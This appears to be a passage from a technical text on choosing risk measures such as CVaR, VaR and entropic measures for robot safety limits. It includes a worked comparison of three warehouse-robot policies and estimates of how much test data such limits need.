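For example, suppose a test shows that losing the laser scanner leads to a crash that costs 10,000, and no such crash occurred in 1,000 ordinary runs. Its probability is at most about 0.3%, so it adds at most 0.003 × 10,000 / 0.01 = 3,000 to CVaR at α = 1%. Reducing that bound to 25 would take about 120,000 runs without such a crash, or separate evidence about how often the scanner fails. The runs support these bounds only if the scanner was as likely to fail in them as it will be in service, which is probably not true of new scanners on a dry test track.

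## Choosing a measure for a given system, with a worked comparison

The right risk measure depends on the system, and a designer can usually rule out most of the candidates by answering a few questions about that system. It helps to answer them in order, because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

### Seven questions about the system

1. What counts as cost, and in which units? Majumdar and Pavone start from the requirement that costs be in money, which they think could also help with insuring robots. If a designer can't put injuries and broken goods on one scale, it is safer to limit them separately. The cost should include only harm, because under CVaR gains can offset losses. Anyone who uses the entropic measure also has to record the unit, since θ means nothing without it.

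2. Is failure all-or-nothing? If all failures are equally bad, a chance constraint is enough and the designer can skip the next two questions. If they differ in severity, VaR is not enough on its own, because it ignores how far a cost exceeds the threshold.

3. How severe and how rare is the worst outcome? CVaR at 5% or 10% works well when the worst failures are only a few times as costly as ordinary ones. If the worst outcome is far more costly and much rarer than α, incident-free runs dilute it. The designer then needs a much smaller α, a spectral measure with weight on a very small tail level, or the entropic measure.

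4. Could the tail be heavy? If so, the entropic measure and EVaR are infinite, which leaves VaR, CVaR and spectral measures whose weights have a maximum. Comparing CVaR with VaR gives a quick warning when VaR is well above zero. Royset uses 100,000 loss values from a study of earthquake damage around Vancouver. At α = 10%, their VaR is 4.39 billion Canadian dollars and their CVaR is 28.92 billion, or 6.6 times as much. For an exponential cost the ratio would be about 1.4.

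5. Can the system increase its exposure? If an operator can add robots that share the same faults, the regulator needs a fixed budget for the whole fleet or a measure such as the entropic one.

6. Does the system replan during a run? A robot under a static CVaR or spectral limit has to remember how much of its reserve it has used. If it can't, the entropic measure or a nested measure is the better choice.

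7. How much data is there? A record of 1,000 runs has 50 in the tail at α = 5% but only one at α = 0.1%. For new systems, Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing the failure distribution of a similar older machine and adding a small probability of an extreme failure. Experts have to guess that probability until real data arrive, and the guess can determine most of the CVaR.

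The answers may conflict. A rare catastrophe may require α = 0.1% when the designer has only 1,000 runs. Raising α to 5% would make the estimate steadier but hide the catastrophe. It is better to keep the small α and state that the limit depends partly on an assumed maximum cost and on stress tests.

### Choosing the tail level

There is little published guidance on choosing α. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) calls 5% a typical level of risk aversion and pairs it with an entropic parameter of −0.95 (in that paper, negative values mean risk aversion). The pairing can't be a general rule, because only the entropic parameter depends on the unit of cost.

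Most researchers try several levels and keep the one that works best, with mixed results:

- In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022), a robot that inserts a peg into a hole did best at α = 50%. Smaller values can make a policy too cautious.
- In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), reducing α from 90% to 10% improved both safety and the success rate, because a robot that avoids danger is more likely to finish a long route.
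- *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) tests planners that are uncertain about their surroundings. On one task, a planner that minimised CVaR had a tail cost of about 20 at every α up to 50%. For a planner that minimised the mean, the figure rose from 14.6 at α = 100% to 167.1 at α = 1%. The exact level mattered much less there than whether the planner considered the tail at all. However, the planners represented their uncertainty with only 200 samples, so the worst 1% was equivalent to two of them.

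*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that α strongly affected failure rates, especially in dangerous conditions, and proposed letting the learner adjust it to the situation. This may be a good way to train a robot, but it is a poor way to regulate one, because a robot that misclassified a dangerous situation as safe would relax its own limit.

The α values in these experiments were chosen to improve performance, but a safety limit has to reflect which harms matter. Designers would therefore do better to start with the worst accident they want the limit to detect and set α no larger than that accident's probability.

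A designer who finds it easier to choose the limit d than the level can also work backwards. A proof in *DRL-ORA* (2023) includes a formula for the smallest tail share whose average cost is still within d:

$$\alpha^*(d) = \inf_{b \ge 0} E\left[(1 + b(Z-d))_+\right]$$

Suppose a policy has a cost of 400 in 0.1% of runs and zero otherwise, and the limit d is 100. The policy meets the CVaR limit if α is at least 0.4% and fails if α is smaller. Reporting this threshold shows how much a decision depends on α.

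### Choosing θ, the weights and the limit

To set θ, the designer can ask what certain cost the operator would accept to avoid a gamble, but a θ chosen from a small gamble can imply extreme caution about a large one. Suppose an operator would accept a certain cost of at most 12.4 to avoid an even chance of losing 20. This modest caution implies θ = 0.05. With that θ, the operator should also accept a certain cost of up to 262 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 400, although the expected loss is only 0.4. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites a theorem by Rabin that makes this a general objection to expected utility, because slight aversion to moderate losses implies an unrealistic aversion to large ones.

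It is therefore better to ask the operator about a loss as large as the catastrophe. An operator who would pay 4, ten times the expected loss, to avoid the one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 400 has a θ of about 0.009. The designer should then check what that value implies for smaller losses.

Comparing a few concrete policies is a more informative way to choose spectral weights than debating the shape of the weight curve. Smith and Chapman do something similar for CVaR and the entropic measure by simulating the best policy at several levels of risk aversion and comparing the resulting costs. If nobody can justify a more complicated curve, CVaR has a practical advantage because, as Royset points out, its single parameter is easy to explain.

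The budget itself gets even less attention in the literature. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits the CVaR of a learned safety estimate and says that the threshold "requires further engineering". The learning algorithm adjusts the threshold after each episode, which may help training, but a regulator needs a limit that the system can't change.

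A budget can be converted into a permitted accident rate. If an accident has a loss of c and every other run has a loss of zero, a CVaR limit of d below c allows the accident with a probability of at most αd/c. With α = 0.1%, d = 100 and c = 400, that is one run in 4,000. A safety board can judge "one collapsed rack in 4,000 shifts" more easily than "a CVaR of 100".

CVaR limits at the usual levels may be stricter than people's own preferences. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (2009) shows that an investor who maximises return under a CVaR limit behaves like one who gives extra weight to outcomes below a reference point. For limits at α = 5% and 1%, the extra weight was well above 2.25, the median Kahneman and Tversky measured in people. This is weak evidence that the limits are too strict, because a safety limit protects other people, and a person's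 attitude to their own gains and losses need not apply to other people's.

### Learning risk preferences from people

Designers can also choose a spectral measure by learning which one best explains how people judge risk in the same kind of task, as Majumdar and Pavone suggest. Singh and colleagues tried this with coherent measures, using data from ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it, while the car made one of four manoeuvres, selected at random, every 1.5 seconds. From one minute of driving, the method inferred both the driver's costs and the set of probabilities that the driver seemed to guard against. When it then predicted another minute of driving, its errors in the distance between the cars were 2.6% to 22% smaller than those of a model in which drivers minimise their mean cost.

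Predicting what people do is easier than finding out what risk they consider acceptable. One driver behaved as if the car in front would brake with a probability between 50% and 85%, when the true probability was 30%. Singh and colleagues had not told the drivers the probabilities, so this driver may have disliked risk or may have misjudged it. A limit based on the inferred measure could therefore repeat the driver's error. Some of the method's wrong predictions for this driver came from overfitting to the short recording.

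*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) objects that this approach doesn't separate what people want from how they make decisions. For example, a driver who keeps a long following distance may consider a collision extremely bad, or may give extra weight to its probability. Both explanations fit the same behaviour but lead to different limits in a new situation.

Well-chosen questions can help separate the explanations. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, start with a finite list of candidate preferences and ask the person to choose between risky options. Each answer reduces the weight on the candidates that fit it badly, and the next question is one on which the remaining candidates disagree. In simulations, this was much faster than asking random questions. The proof that the method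 finds the right preference assumes that preference is on the list, and Cheng and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated people.

People may not have a fixed risk preference to find. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game in which each pump of a balloon risks bursting it. The risk-averse player based decisions partly on whether the balloon had burst in the previous round. A safety board might choose a stricter limit just after an accident than it would a year later.

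It also matters whose preferences are learned. A driver in a simulator can't be hurt, and a warehouse manager doesn't face the same danger as someone working beside the robot. Royset notes that finding the right utility function is hard even for one person and harder when several people have a stake. Learned preferences are more useful for checking a proposed limit than for setting it.

### Three policies for a warehouse robot

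Suppose a robot moves crates in a warehouse, and a run is one eight-hour shift. Costs are in hundreds of dollars. The operator has three policies that do the same amount of work:

- P drops a crate in 6% of shifts, at a cost of 10.
- Q damages a shelf in 4% of shifts, at a cost of 30.
- R knocks over a loaded rack in 0.1% of shifts, at a cost of 400.

All other shifts cost nothing. The limits in the table are invented, but they are of a size that an operator might choose.

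| Measure | P | Q | R | Limit | Policies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 | P, R |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Q, R |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 24 | 8 | 20 | P, R |
| CVaR at 0.1% | 10 | 30 | 400 | 100 | P, Q |
| Entropic, θ = 0.005 | 0.61 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1 | P |
| Entropic, θ = 0.05 | 0.76 | 2.6 | 262 | 10 | P, Q |
| Distortion, g(s) = √s | 2.4 | 6 | 12.6 | 10 | P, Q |

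CVaR at 5% ranks R as the safest policy, although R is the only one that can knock over a rack. One in 50 of the shifts in R's worst 5% has a cost of 400 and the rest have zero cost, so the average is 8. Every shift in P's worst 5% involves a dropped crate, and the average cost is 10. The ranking changes as α shrinks: P has the lowest CVaR below 4%, and R has the highest below about 1.3%.

Perrier gives a similar example of two measures giving conflicting results, using an invented supply chain with forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. Replacing all three stages with AI lowered VaR at 5% from 42.8 to 30.6 but raised CVaR at 5% from 50.5 to 63.1. In a second simulation, which modelled failures as moves between states such as "operational" and "major failure", AI raised both measures. Perrier assumed that AI would bring rare, extreme failures, so the results are not evidence about real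 warehouses. They show that whether AI appears to raise risk can depend on the model of how failures spread as well as on the measure.

### Combining a chance constraint with CVaR

None of these limits controls both frequent small incidents and rare large ones well. CVaR at 0.1% would still be 30 for Q if the robot damaged a shelf in every shift. The chance constraint would accept R even if it knocked over a rack in one shift out of 20. The operator can cover both problems by requiring a policy to meet two conditions:

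$$P(Z > 5) \le 5\% \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1\%}(Z) \le 100$$

P fails the chance constraint and R fails the CVaR limit, so only Q passes, even though it has the highest mean cost. The operator might reasonably object, because P fails by one percentage point and has the lowest-cost incidents. Raising the chance constraint's threshold from 5 to 10 would let P pass, and adding the limit of 1 on the mean would then exclude Q. Such a revision is legitimate if the reason for it is that dropped crates are tolerable. Raising the CVaR limit to 400 so that R could pass would be much harder to defend.

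The decision to reject R depends on its estimated 0.1% probability of a collapsed rack. The next table shows the highest probability that each limit would allow.

| Limit | Highest probability allowed for R |
|---|---|
| VaR at 5% ≤ 5 | 5% |
| Mean ≤ 1 | 0.25% |
| CVaR at 5% ≤ 20 | 0.25% |
| Entropic, θ = 0.005, ≤ 1 | 0.08% |
| Distortion √s ≤ 10 | 0.06% |
| CVaR at 0.1% ≤ 100, and so the combined rule | 0.025% |
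| Entropic, θ = 0.05, ≤ 10 | one in 750 million |

Under the combined rule, R fails by a factor of four. If its true probability of collapse were 0.05%, its CVaR at 0.1% would be 200 and it would still fail. If the probability were 0.01%, its CVaR would be 40 and it would pass, although the loss from a collapse would be the same.

If the estimate comes from one collapse in 1,000 shifts, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of collapse runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. That range includes the cut-off for every limit in the table except VaR and the entropic measure at θ = 0.05. Those two give a clear answer only because the collapse barely affects VaR, while the entropic limit allows almost no chance of it. For the other limits, 1,000 shifts are too few to tell whether R is acceptable.

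Showing with 95% confidence that R's probability of collapse per shift is at most 0.025% would take about 12,000 shifts without a collapse, or 200 days for twenty robots working three shifts a day. Even if the true probability were only 0.01%, well within the limit, R would have just a 30% chance of completing the trial without a collapse. A longer trial that permits one or two collapses would be less likely to reject R when it meets the limit, but more dangerous for anyone nearby.

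A simulator avoids the danger but may underestimate the probability. In the robot navigation study, the collision rate was 1.7% in simulation and 8.0% on the real robot, though both figures are imprecise. If the 0.1% estimate for R came from a simulator and the real probability were higher by the same factor, R's CVaR at 5% would be about 38, and R would fail even the limit under which it ranked safest.

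Making the accident less severe may be easier than proving that it is rare. If anchoring the racks reduced the cost of a collision from 400 to 100, R would meet the CVaR limit however likely collisions were, and the chance constraint would allow such collisions in up to 5% of shifts. The operator would then need only a few hundred shifts to check R, plus good evidence that the anchors hold.
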